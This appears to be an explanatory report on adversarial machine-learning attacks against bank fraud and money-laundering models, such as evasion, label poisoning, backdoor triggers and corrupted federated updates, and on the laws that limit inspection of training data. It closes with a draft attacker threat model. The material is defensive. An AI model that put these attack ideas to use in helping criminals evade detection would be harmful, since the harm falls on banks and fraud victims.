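# Adversarial attacks and data poisoning against fraud and money-laundering detection models under privacy constraints

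## How banks train models to catch fraud and money laundering

In payment fraud, a thief steals money by using a stolen card, taking over somebody's account, or persuading the account holder to send a payment. Criminals then launder the money by moving it through accounts and companies until its origin is hard to trace. Banks look for fraud because it costs them and their customers money, and for laundering because anti-money laundering (AML) law requires them to.

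Many banks now use machine learning to detect fraud and money laundering. A model learns from past cases what illicit payments and accounts tend to look like, then scores new ones. Criminals make some of the transactions in the training data and some of those the model later scores, so they can interfere at both stages. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks on models of any kind.

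Supervisors often count AI use in banks but seldom count fraud models separately. More than 85% of the euro area's largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises, use AI in some form, according to an ECB speech of February 2026. In Britain, 86% of the 196 financial firms that took part in the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) use AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warn against comparing the two years directly because the respondents and the scope changed. Both figures also include coding assistants and office software. The EU's banking authority, EBA (2025), lists fraud detection and real-time transaction monitoring among banks' uses of AI.

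The ECB met 13 banks between May and August 2025, and ten of them used AI for fraud detection (*AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). According to the ECB, those ten were about 26% of the large banks with such a system in production, which implies a total of about 38. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, put the number of large banks in the 2024 reporting round at 110, so about a third of them probably had such a system in production. The share depends on what counts as AI. Singh and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether the term in EU law covers logistic regression, an older statistical method that some banks use for fraud detection.

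There is less evidence for AML. In the United States, the New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024) found that some of the largest institutions had invested heavily in machine learning or in exploring it, but most smaller ones had not, mainly because of the cost and because they did not know how much credit supervisors would give them for it.

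### One payment through a fraud model

Suppose a customer sends £400 at eleven at night to someone they have never paid before. Before the money leaves, the bank's system looks up the customer's recent history, turns it into numbers and feeds them to the model, which returns a score. This takes seconds at most. If the score falls below a threshold, the payment goes through and no person looks at it. If the score is higher, the bank holds the payment and asks the customer about it, or passes it to an investigator. The banks at the ECB workshops described much the same arrangement, in which models run in real time and raise alerts for fraud specialists to follow up. All of them involved a person at some stage, though sometimes only afterwards, such as when a client complains.

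To train the next version of the model, the bank needs a label for each payment that records what it really was. For fraud, the label comes mostly from the customer. If the bank stops a payment and asks the customer about it, the answer may arrive within minutes. If the payment goes through, the bank has to wait for the customer to notice something wrong, which can take days or months. EU payment law gives customers up to 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise. The bank counts a payment as genuine until someone objects, so most "genuine" labels in a fraud data set mean only that nobody has complained yet.

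When a bank trains on last month's payments, some of the frauds among them are still labeled as legitimate because customers haven't reported them yet. Waiting for the complaints gives the bank cleaner labels, but leaves the model with no examples of the newest frauds.

Some labels stay wrong however long the bank waits. Customers overlook small thefts on their statements. They also dispute purchases they made, either because they don't recognise the shop's trading name or because they want a refund. Scams cause a worse problem because the criminal can, in effect, choose the label. A victim who believes the caller is from the police may tell the bank that the payment is theirs and should go ahead, and the bank then has the customer's own confirmation that a fraudulent payment was genuine.

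### One account through AML monitoring

Laundering rarely shows in a single payment. For example, a small company's account might receive thirty deposits in a week from people with no visible connection to one another, then send most of the money abroad. Each transfer looks ordinary on its own. Transaction monitoring, the automated search of payments and accounts for signs of laundering, is meant to detect the combination.

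*Deep Learning Approaches for Anti-Money Laundering on Mobile Transactions* (Fan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) describes how banks usually handle suspicious activity, based partly on discussions with specialists at banks in Singapore. Automated systems apply fixed rules and raise alerts. The bank's AML team, which is separate from the departments that deal with clients, reviews each alert and confirms or dismisses the suspicion. The bank reports confirmed suspicions to the state's financial intelligence unit in a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR).

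Machine learning can replace a rule-based system or sort the alerts it produces. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model that sorted alerts, which removed at least a third of a rule-based system's false alerts and kept 98.8% of the true ones.

In money-laundering detection, the label is the analyst's decision, which can take weeks or months. A suspicious pattern may need weeks to build up before it triggers an alert, and the analyst then needs time to review it. American rules give a bank 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after it detects the grounds for suspicion, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The bank rarely hears anything after filing, whether the authorities investigate for years or never act on the report, so its file usually ends with the SAR. Confidentiality rules also restrict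 who may use the SAR as a training label.

In AML work, Fan and colleagues distinguish detecting suspicion from determining whether an offence took place. Nearly all of a bank's labels concern suspicion, so a model trained on them learns to predict what the bank's analysts would report. Nobody can measure from inside the bank how much those reports overlap with actual laundering.

The positive labels include innocent customers. According to *Project Aurora* (2023), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) report on detecting laundering across banks, growing regulation and the risk of penalties have made banks defensive, which can lead them to report too much. The negative labels are probably worse. Some come from alerts that a busy analyst dismissed, but most come from accounts that never set off an alert, so no one checked them. BIS estimates that criminals launder 2 to 5% of world GDP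 each year and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money. A great deal of laundering could therefore be among the records that a bank treats as clean. These figures do not give an error rate for the labels, because police can know about money they fail to seize and, as BIS acknowledges, the total is hard to estimate.

A bank also sees only its own part of a scheme. If money passes through five accounts at five banks, each bank sees one account with money coming in and going out. This limited view is the main reason banks want to train models together.

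### Features and retraining

A raw payment record contains little more than an amount, a time and two account numbers. It becomes more informative when compared with what the customer normally does. Banks therefore compute features, which are numbers that summarise the customer's history, such as how large the payment is relative to the customer's average, how many payments the account made in the past hour, and whether it has paid this recipient before.

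Shahbazi and colleagues list in full the features they used for AML. Their data set, a synthetic one from IBM, has 5,078,345 transactions among 518,573 accounts over 18 days, and 5,177 of the transactions (0.10%) are illicit. They describe each account with 14 features, including the number of payments in and out, the mean and spread of the amounts in each direction, and the type of owner. They describe each payment with 11, including the amount, the hour, the payment format and whether the currency changed.

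Some of these inputs need to be transformed before a model can use them well. A few very large transfers would outweigh the rest of the data, so the amount x becomes log(1 + x), which turns 100 into about 4.6 and 1,000,000 into about 13.8. The hour becomes a point on a circle, represented by a sine and a cosine, so that 23:00 and midnight are close together.

The account holder controls much of this list, which is the important point for security. A customer decides the number, size, timing and recipients of payments, and can therefore give an account a chosen profile by using it in a certain way for long enough.

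Fraud changes, so banks periodically retrain their models on newer records. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks at the ECB workshops let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, because the banks wanted their models to stay stable and auditable. This helps defenders, since a bad record can't affect the model until the next training run, and the bank can examine the data before then. It is less clear how well banks do this, as only a few of the 13 said that they effectively apply data management standards in practice and adapt them to AI. The ECB cautions against generalising from such a small group.

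Retraining also creates a feedback loop. Investigators review what the model flags, and their verdicts become new labels in the training data. They don't review crime that the model misses, so unless a victim complains, it enters the next training set labelled as normal behaviour.

### Trees, sequences and graphs

Banks mainly use tree ensembles. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is over £300, whether the payee is new, or whether the customer changed their password today. Each path through the tests ends in a score. A single tree is crude, so banks combine hundreds. In a random forest, the trees grow independently and the model averages their results. In gradient boosting, they grow one after another, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. The ECB reports that the workshop banks typically use gradient boosting for fraud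 detection and that none had adopted generative AI for it. Trees use features that people design, and their scores change in jumps because payments of £299 and £301 can fall on different sides of a test.

Neural networks can process a customer's payments directly and in order, keeping a running summary of recent activity that is updated with every payment. They can pick up a pattern such as a tiny purchase followed by a very large one, even if nobody wrote a feature for it. In the sample that Singh and colleagues describe, banks used neural networks mainly for fraud detection and much less for credit scoring.

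Graph models treat accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. Each layer of a graph neural network combines the numbers describing each account with those of the accounts it exchanges payments with, so after two layers an account's numbers reflect accounts two transfers away. This suits laundering detection because laundering often leaves a recognizable pattern of transfers, in which money fans out from one account to many, moves in a circle back to its owner, or gathers from many accounts and scatters again.

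### Measuring a model when crime is rare

Because almost all payments are legitimate, some common measures of model quality are nearly useless. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are illicit, a model that flags 80% of the illicit payments (its recall) and 1% of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate) raises 800 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are illicit, is 800 out of 10,790, or about 7.4%.

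In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of illicit payments,

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

When p is as small as 0.001, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 44% with no change in recall.

Now suppose an attack lowers recall to 60% without changing the false-positive rate. The last column shows a useless model for comparison.

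| | Before the attack | After the attack | A model that never raises an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit payments caught | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| Illicit payments missed | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 5.7% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 98.98% | 98.96% | 99.90% |

The criminals get twice as many payments through, but accuracy (the share of all payments the model classifies correctly) falls by only 0.02 percentage points. The useless model has the highest accuracy of the three. Investigators would not notice much either, because their queue shrinks by less than 2%, from 10,790 alerts to 10,590.

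Recall reveals the damage, but the bank can compute it only if it knows what it missed. If victims eventually report half of the missed frauds, the bank measures a recall of 89% before the attack (800 of 900 known cases) and 75% after it (600 of 800). Both figures are too high, but the drop is visible. Money laundering may have no victim to report it. If none of the missed cases come to light, the bank measures a recall of 100% both before and after the attack.

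Recall and precision both depend on where the bank sets its alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more crime but raises more false alerts. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the PR-AUC. A perfect model has a PR-AUC of 1, while a model that scores payments at random has one roughly equal to the share of payments that are illicit, which is 0.001 in this example.

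Shahbazi and colleagues' best graph network reached a PR-AUC of 64.85% on the IBM data, where chance would give about 0.1%. XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, reached 38.46% on the same features. A graph network of matching size that passed information only in the direction of the payments scored about 34%, worse than XGBoost, so using a graph was not enough by itself. The better network also passed information backwards, updated its description of each payment at every layer, and numbered the payments at each account. But it was the only graph network trained with focal loss, a formula that gives more weight to hard cases, so some of its advantage may not come from its design.

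Results in a bank would probably be worse. The account statistics, as the paper describes them, cover all the transactions in the data set, including those in the test period, but a live system has no data on future transactions. The labels in synthetic data are also complete and correct, because its creators put the crimes there.

### Four kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misses it. For example, a thief with a stolen card might make a few small purchases at the kind of shop the cardholder already uses, instead of buying one expensive television. The model is unchanged, but the payments score below its threshold for flagging fraud.

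In data poisoning, an attacker influences the training records or labels so that the trained model errs in the attacker's favour. For example, a criminal group sends many transfers of a particular kind between accounts it controls. Nobody complains, so the transfers go into the next training set as genuine, and the retrained model gives lower fraud scores to transfers of that kind, whoever makes them. Poisoning and evasion overlap, because fraud that the current model misses and nobody reports is wrongly labelled as genuine in later training data, even if nobody planned it.

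When several banks train a model together by exchanging updates, which are the changes each bank's training makes to the model's internal numbers, an attacker can poison the model by sending a corrupted update. For example, an intruder in one bank's systems might submit an update that pushes the shared model to treat payments to a certain country as safe. Inspecting that bank's customer records may not reveal the attack, because the intruder may not have altered them.

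Either kind of poisoning can plant a backdoor, a rule that makes a model misclassify only inputs that contain a chosen trigger. For example, a model might give a low fraud score to any payment with a certain odd phrase in its reference line, but catch other fraud as well as before. Ordinary test payments do not contain the phrase, so recall, precision and PR-AUC all look normal.

### Three privacy techniques

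In federated learning, several institutions train one model without sharing their records. Each bank trains the current model on its own data and sends only the update to a server, which combines the updates into a new version for the next round. BIS tested this and other ways of pooling data on synthetic payments. Joint approaches detected laundering networks better than banks working alone. The best results came from a simulation that gathered protected transaction data from several countries in one place. Data protection and localisation laws would make such a system hard to build. BIS suggests federated learning across borders as an alternative, though it may detect less laundering.

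Differential privacy adds random noise to put a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. A common looser version allows a very small amount beyond that factor.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the banks' updates but no single update. In a common design, each pair of banks agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total. Banks would want to hide their updates because an update can reveal information about the customers behind it. But the masking also prevents the server from checking updates individually to find a corrupted one sent by a bank.

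## Establishing who may inspect the training data

Anyone who wants to search a training set for poisoned records first needs access to it, which a bank may refuse for legal or commercial reasons. The law may forbid the disclosure, or allow it only on conditions that the bank has not yet met. Even where the law allows disclosure, the bank may not want a competitor to learn who its customers are, or a contract may require it to keep the workings of a supplier's software secret. The bank may answer in every case that the data is confidential, so it helps to ask which provision applies. A bank can meet a condition or renegotiate a contract, but nobody can negotiate away a legal ban.

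Who may inspect the training data also depends on whether the model detects fraud or money laundering, because customers already know about the frauds they report but must not find out that the bank suspects them of laundering.

### Data protection rules for training data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes most payment records. Britain has a close copy, the UK GDPR. The United States has no single equivalent, and its banks follow several narrower federal and state privacy laws. Article 5 of the GDPR contains the main principles, and Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces it in *CHAPTER II*.

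Purpose limitation means a bank must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in a way that conflicts with them. If a new use rests on neither consent nor a specific law, the bank considers how closely the purposes are linked, how it got the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards exist. A bank that trains a fraud model and then checks the training records for tampering is pursuing one purpose, or two very close ones, so it should pass this test easily. A software vendor that wants to keep the same records to build a product for other banks would find the test harder to pass.

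Data minimisation is the rule that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Banks can cite it when they remove fields from a file, but the remaining data must still be adequate. If a check does not work without the account numbers, the bank has an argument for including them. The inspector should be able to name the check that each field is needed for.

The GDPR also gives banks a reason to look for poisoning. Its accuracy principle requires them to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, such as a false label on a customer. Article 5 also requires them to protect personal data against unlawful processing and accidental damage.

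Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a bank may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The GDPR does not set a number of years, so for most fraud data the bank has to choose a retention period and justify it.

Article 10 of the GDPR has stricter rules for data on criminal convictions and offences. A bank may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Article 10 alone does not make clear whether a suspicion counts, but Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, the EU's new AML rulebook, suggests that it can. Its Article 76 lets banks process offence data where this is strictly necessary to prevent laundering or terrorist financing, provided that their procedures distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A training set with a single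 "illicit" column loses that distinction. It is also harder to check for poisoning, because an inspector would want to know whether a label came from a customer, an analyst or a court.

The Regulation entered into force in July 2024, but most of it applies only from 10 July 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1624* (2024). Until then, banks follow national laws based on an earlier directive. The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating amendments to EU digital law in April 2026.

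### Whether banks need consent to share

*Can AI Fix Anti-Money Laundering?* (Connelly, 2026) lists "data-privacy constraints" among several burdens on banks that build AI systems alone. This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the one engineers often use to justify federated learning, that the GDPR bars banks from sharing customer data without consent.

A bank can process personal data without consent if it has another lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. The article lists six bases, and the bank needs at least one of them: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the legitimate interests of the bank or a third party.

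Consent would be a poor basis for catching criminals. People must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, so a launderer could opt out. A bank that asked a suspect for permission to share its suspicion would also alert the suspect.

Legal obligation covers much of what a bank does alone, since AML law requires it to monitor customers and report suspicions. It fits sharing between banks less well, because the obligation has to come from EU or national law and the main sharing schemes are voluntary.

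Legitimate interests are the most likely legal basis for sharing data about fraud. Recital 47 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble names fraud prevention as such an interest. The bank must still show that the processing is necessary and that the customer's interests or rights do not override its own. Better privacy technology makes it harder to show that exchanging raw payments is necessary, because banks may be able to get the same result by exchanging pseudonymised records or model updates. The possible harm to customers matters too, because someone whom one bank wrongly marks as a fraudster could lose accounts at several others.

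Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime. A firm that relies on one does not have to weigh it against the customer's interests, but the processing must still be necessary. According to the British government's *Guidance on the information sharing measures* (2025), the change was due to take effect in 2026.

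Even with a lawful basis, a bank must satisfy the rules on purpose, minimisation and offence data, and it owes its customers a separate duty of confidence. A pool of every customer's raw payments, open to every participating bank, would probably fail the necessity test. The engineers may therefore be right that banks cannot pool everything, but the obstacle is necessity, and consent would be an impractical way around it, and not the only one.

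### Secrecy about suspicions

For AML models, the strictest limits come from the rules on suspicious activity reports (SARs). In the United States, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the federal rule as it stood in August 2026, prohibits banks and their employees and agents from disclosing a SAR or "any information that would reveal the existence of a ...". If someone subpoenas a SAR, the bank must withhold it and notify FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives SARs.

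The same rule lets a bank disclose the underlying facts, transactions and documents, provided that nobody involved in the transaction learns of the report. The bank may show the report to FinCEN, law enforcement and the regulators that examine its AML compliance. It may also share reports within its own corporate structure for purposes consistent with the US reporting law, as regulations or guidance determine. The ban also applies to the bank's agents, and the rule has no express exception for an outside contractor who wants to validate a model.

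A training set can reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists even if it doesn't include the report. A column marking which customers the bank reported does this, and so does a file containing only the transactions behind past reports, if the recipient knows how the bank chose them. The SAR confidentiality rule does not mention machine learning, so it is less clear whether the rule covers a model update computed from SAR labels. That presumably depends on whether anyone could work out from the update that a particular report exists.

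The EU ban is wider in one respect, because it also covers alerts that an analyst dismissed. Under Article 73 of Regulation 2024/1624, a bank may not tell the customer or third parties that it has reported a suspicion, or that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's transactions for one. Banks may disclose this information to supervisors, to members of the same group that follow the group's rules, and for criminal investigations. Two banks involved in the same transaction may also share it if both are in the EU or a country with equivalent rules, and both are subject to professional secrecy and data protection requirements.

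In Britain, under section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, someone in a regulated business commits the offence of tipping off by revealing that a report exists, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. A disclosure to a careful validator bound by confidentiality may carry little such risk, but the bank has to judge the risk each time, and a mistake could be a crime.

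### Legal routes for sharing between banks

Each of the three jurisdictions has created a route by which banks can exchange information about suspected crime. All three are voluntary.

In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information about possible laundering or terrorist financing. They must first register with FinCEN and check that the recipient has registered too. In June 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced updated guidance that also covers suspected fraud. Banks may share personal data and alerts from transaction monitoring systems, in real time and in any format, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's summary. They still may not share suspicious activity reports (SARs), except with partners in a joint filing.

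The protection for fraud data is less secure than the announcement suggests. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, points out that no court has tested the safe harbour and that the statute covers laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud. A later administration could rewrite the guidance. But FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), which the new guidance replaced, already listed fraud among the crimes whose proceeds banks could share information about. Sidley's *Beyond AML* describes a July 2026 letter in which the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, backed the new guidance.

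Banks may use information they receive under section 314(b) only to combat money laundering and the crimes behind it. The 2020 fact sheet listed the permitted uses as identifying and reporting suspicious activity, deciding whether to open an account or carry out a transaction, and complying with AML requirements. Training or checking an AML model could plausibly count as compliance, but the list does not mention it.

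Firms in Britain do not need a special legal power to share information, but before 2024 they worried that customers would sue them for breach of confidence. Since 15 January 2024, section 188 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* has removed that liability when one regulated firm sends customer information directly to another under certain conditions. Either the recipient must have asked for the information, with reason to believe that the sender holds something useful about the customer, or the sender must have decided to drop the customer, refuse them a product or restrict their account because of concerns about economic crime.

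Section 189 of the 2023 Act extends similar protection to sharing through an intermediary, such as the operator of a shared database. It covers only some firms, including banks and payment institutions, and only the second situation. The Act therefore protects a bank that uploads a current customer's details only if the bank has already decided to act against that customer. According to British government guidance, the protections do not cover sharing outside the UK.

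The Act does not change data protection law, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that section 188 removes civil but not criminal liability. A bank that fully complied with the Act could still commit the offence of tipping off.

The EU's route is the newest and most detailed. Article 75 of Regulation 2024/1624 will allow banks to form partnerships with one another and with public authorities. Members may exchange customers' identities, transactions and risk factors, along with their own suspicions, where this is strictly necessary for customer checks or for reporting suspicions. Before a partnership starts, its members must assess the risks to personal data, and supervisors must verify the arrangements. Members must log every exchange. They may share information about a suspicious transaction report only if the financial intelligence unit that received the report agrees.

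Several of these conditions affect shared models. Members may share information only about customers who present a higher risk, fall into certain listed categories, or need further investigation to establish their risk. They may share machine learning output only if a human has adequately overseen the process, a rule that might also cover model updates. They may not pass on what they receive, with a few exceptions, none of which covers software vendors or outside validators. Under Article 76, if a bank lets an AI system make decisions about customers, the system may process only data from the bank's customer checks. On a strict reading, that would keep information from partner banks out of the system.

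The authorities have yet to explain how they will interpret these provisions. The EU's new AML authority and the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, plan to consult on joint guidelines in the first half of 2027. Article 75 applies from 10 July 2027, so the first partnerships may have to start without final guidance.

All three routes are mainly for sharing information about people whom somebody already suspects or is investigating. This limits their use against poisoning, because the attacker's records have been accepted as genuine and may belong to accounts that no bank suspects. The routes can still help once one bank notices something. If a British bank closes an account for moving stolen money, it can warn a second bank where the same person has an account, and the second bank can re-examine the payments it had labelled as genuine. But two banks that suspect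 nothing cannot use these routes to look for patterns across their ordinary customers.

### What banks withhold by choice

Banks share less information than the law allows. The Home Office's *Economic crime information sharing* (2026), a British consultation paper, describes sharing as "technically possible in most circumstances" but constrained in practice. It attributes this to complicated laws, incompatible data formats, cost, and a culture of caution in which firms worry about their reputations, regulators and lawsuits. Firms increasingly use the direct route under the 2023 Act but still make little use of the intermediary route.

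That last finding rests on what the Home Office calls anecdotal feedback, and the paper gives no figures for how often banks refuse or why. The government also promoted the laws that the paper describes, though the paper freely criticises their complexity. The paper does show that when a bank says "we can't share that", it may mean that it is unwilling to take the risk.

Fear of a lawsuit is somewhere between a legal limit and a commercial one. Stipano points out that a customer can always sue. This is true even if the bank has followed the rules, so caution may be reasonable where the gain from sharing is small.

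Other limits are purely commercial. A vendor that trains one fraud model on data from many banks might refuse to show a client bank how it computes its features, because competitors could copy them, and it would have to keep the other banks' records confidential. The client would then rely on training data it cannot inspect, however carefully it looks after its own. When the client signs or renews the contract, it can ask for a description of where the labels come from, or for the right to send in an independent tester. Data protection law would not prevent the vendor from agreeing to the first request, and would at most put conditions on the second.

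### Who may see what

The table below applies these rules to six possible inspectors. It shows what the law appears to allow in the three jurisdictions, including the EU rules that apply from July 2027, though a bank may still refuse access. In pseudonymised records, codes replace names and account numbers. These records generally remain personal data in the bank's hands because the bank can reverse the codes.

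| Inspector | Raw payments | Pseudonymised records | Analysts' decisions | SARs | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's data team | Yes, as far as the task requires | Yes | Yes, as far as the task requires | Only for AML purposes | Yes |
| Independent validator | Yes, if the test requires them | Yes | In-house: yes. Outside: doubtful, especially in the EU | In-house: for AML purposes. Outside: no express route in the US or EU | Yes |
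| Software vendor | Under contract, if the service requires them | Under contract | Doubtful in the EU; elsewhere only if they reveal no SAR | No express route in the US or EU | If the contract allows |
| Partner bank | Mainly about suspects, through a sharing route | Usually as for raw payments, but easier to justify | Mainly about suspects, through a sharing route | US: joint SARs only. UK: if not tipping off. EU: same transaction, or with the intelligence unit's agreement | By agreement, if they reveal no customer data |
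| Operator of a shared system | Mainly about suspects; in the UK, after the bank acts against the customer | Usually as for raw payments, but easier to justify | Doubtful in the EU; elsewhere only if they reveal no SAR | No express route in the US or EU | Yes, but only their sum under secure aggregation |
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it supervises AML | Yes, if someone has kept them |

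The in-house validator is probably best placed to look for poisoning in an AML model, because this person can be independent of the model's developers and still see the decisions behind the labels. The AML supervisor has the widest access, but it oversees many banks and is unlikely to search one bank's training set record by record. The data team has nearly as much access, but it built the model and would be checking its own work. For a fraud model the choice is wider, because an outside specialist can work with customers' complaints without seeing a SAR.

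### What the restrictions cost a poisoning check

Pseudonyms that change over time can hide an account's history from an inspector. Suppose an account makes 20 payments a month for six months, and all 120 enter the training set labelled as genuine. The inspector looks for accounts that contribute more than 100 records, since a few accounts with an unusually large share of the data could be steering the model. If the bank changes its pseudonyms every month, this account appears as six accounts with 20 records each, all below the inspector's threshold.

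If two banks use different codes for the same account number, an inspector cannot connect a payment leaving one bank with its arrival at the other. A circle of transfers then looks like a set of unrelated payments.

To check for poisoning, a bank can use the same code for an account throughout the data. This makes customers easier to identify, because someone who knows when a customer gets paid and how much rent they pay may be able to pick them out. The GDPR mentions pseudonymisation as a safeguard but does not prescribe how often codes should change, so the bank can keep them stable and compensate by letting fewer people see the file.

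Data minimisation can also hide links between accounts. Fifty accounts with different owners may look independent until a device identifier shows that somebody operates them all from one phone. A bank that removed this identifier because the model did not use it has also removed the evidence linking the accounts.

Deletion matters most when an attack is slow or discovered late. Article 77 of Regulation 2024/1624 requires banks to keep AML records unredacted for five years after the customer relationship ends. They must then delete the personal data, unless other laws require them to keep it or an authority orders an extension of up to five more years. If a criminal closes an account in June 2028, the bank would normally delete the personal data in June 2033. The required records include the bank's assessments of alerts that led to no report, which helps anyone who later asks why an analyst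 dismissed one. The American rule requires banks to keep SARs and their supporting documents for five years after filing, but it does not cover alerts that never led to a SAR.

Five years should be enough for most investigations. A more likely problem is that these rules cover the original records but not the training set. A bank may still have a payment from three years ago but have since overwritten its label, so nobody can establish what the model learned from it. To prevent this, the bank would need to keep a dated copy of each training set and justify the storage under the GDPR. It could argue that it needs the copy for as long as it uses the model. Even that may be too short, because the model's mistakes can remain in the labels used to train later models.

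SAR secrecy is the biggest obstacle to AML checks. Suppose a bank's system raises 500 alerts, and analysts dismiss 460 and report 40. The bank has to hide the outcomes of all 500 from an outside inspector, because blanking out only the 40 reports would reveal which alerts were reported.

An inspector who cannot see the analysts' decisions cannot compare them. If ten accounts show the same pattern of transfers and analysts reported nine of them, the tenth warrants review. The analyst who dismissed it may have had a good reason, made a mistake or taken a bribe, but in each case the dismissal trained the model to treat the pattern as possibly innocent. Without the decisions, the ten accounts look equally suspicious, and the inspector has no reason to single out the tenth.

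The American rule allows a partial workaround, because banks may disclose the underlying transactions. An outside specialist could label a mixed sample of accounts without knowing what the analysts had decided, and the bank's AML team could then compare the two sets of labels internally. But the specialist would see only the payments, without the analysts' notes or the customers' explanations, so many disagreements would have causes other than poisoning.

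## Writing down who could attack the model and how

Security engineers start with a threat model, a written description of each plausible attacker, because a test designed for one attacker will probably miss another. A thief with a stolen card, for example, does different things to a model than an analyst who takes bribes. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A bank should also write down how much money and effort an attack would take, which suggests who would try it, and what trace it would leave, which suggests what records to keep.

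### How researchers classify attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life. It shortens the name of the field to "AML", which can confuse readers at banks, where the abbreviation means anti-money laundering.

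Attackers can have three goals. An integrity violation makes the model give the answer the attacker wants, such as a low score for a stolen-card payment. An availability breakdown makes the system unusable, for example by flooding investigators with false alerts. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. Most criminals want an integrity violation, but the other two can help them get it. For example, extra false alerts leave investigators less time to check each one.

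An attack can happen during training or after deployment. An attacker using a backdoor usually needs access at both stages, first to plant the trigger and later to use it.

The taxonomy lists six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the inputs it later scores, and the source code. The fifth is the ability to query the model and see its answers. The sixth, "label limit", concerns whether the attacker can choose the labels on training records. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the records and somebody else labels them. A criminal group that sends money between its own accounts is in roughly this position, except that it can predict that the transfers will be labelled genuine in a fraud model's training set.

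An attacker's knowledge of the model can be full (white-box), partial (grey-box), or minimal (black-box). Vassilev and colleagues mention finance when they describe a grey-box attacker who knows which features the model uses and has data similar to its training set. An outsider could gain this knowledge from a leaked feature list and an old extract of customer records, without anyone stealing the model.

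Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, apply similar ideas to finance and sort attacks into 17 types: six kinds of poisoning during training, four kinds of evasion once the model is in use, and seven that target the surrounding operation through hidden instructions to language models or deepfakes that defeat identity checks. Launderers can use deepfakes to open accounts in false names.

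The most useful part of their survey for a threat model is its account of the access that each kind of data poisoning requires. Changing labels requires access to historical data or a badly controlled labelling process, which suggests an insider. Changing features requires access to the systems that compute them, which a supplier may have. Adding records requires only the ability to get some transactions into the next training run, which any customer can do.

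Zeng and colleagues give added records and backdoors in shared training their highest risk rating. This rating is a judgement about possible harm, with little evidence from banks to support it. The four experiments they discuss on added records used photographs, artificial two-dimensional points, and data on how people use cloud services, rather than bank transactions.

### Six attackers

The table is a first draft of a threat model for a bank that buys some of its software and trains a model jointly with others. None of the research described here estimates how much money an attempt would cost, so the cost column lists what the attacker would have to spend or risk.

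| Attacker | Goal | Can change | Knows | Cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster using stolen accounts | Take money before the victim notices | Amount, time and recipient of payments | Whether each payment went through | Stolen accounts that the bank may block | Declined payments, complaints |
| Laundering network | Keep moving money without a report | Payments and history of its own accounts | Its whole scheme, little about the model | Accounts, recruits, fees, months of preparation | Links between accounts, often at several banks |
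| Insider who closes alerts | Protect certain customers | Labels on the alerts they handle | Alert rules and review habits | Their job and liberty; for the briber, the bribe | Name and time on each decision |
| Software or data supplier | Create a blind spot to use or sell | Code, model, features or outside data | Often more than the bank | Its business, or a hacker's effort to break in | Version history, scores that shift after an update |
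| Malicious or hacked partner bank | Weaken detection of chosen payments | Its own records and updates | The shared model and its own data | Its licence, or a hacker's effort to break in | Its updates, if anyone may read them |
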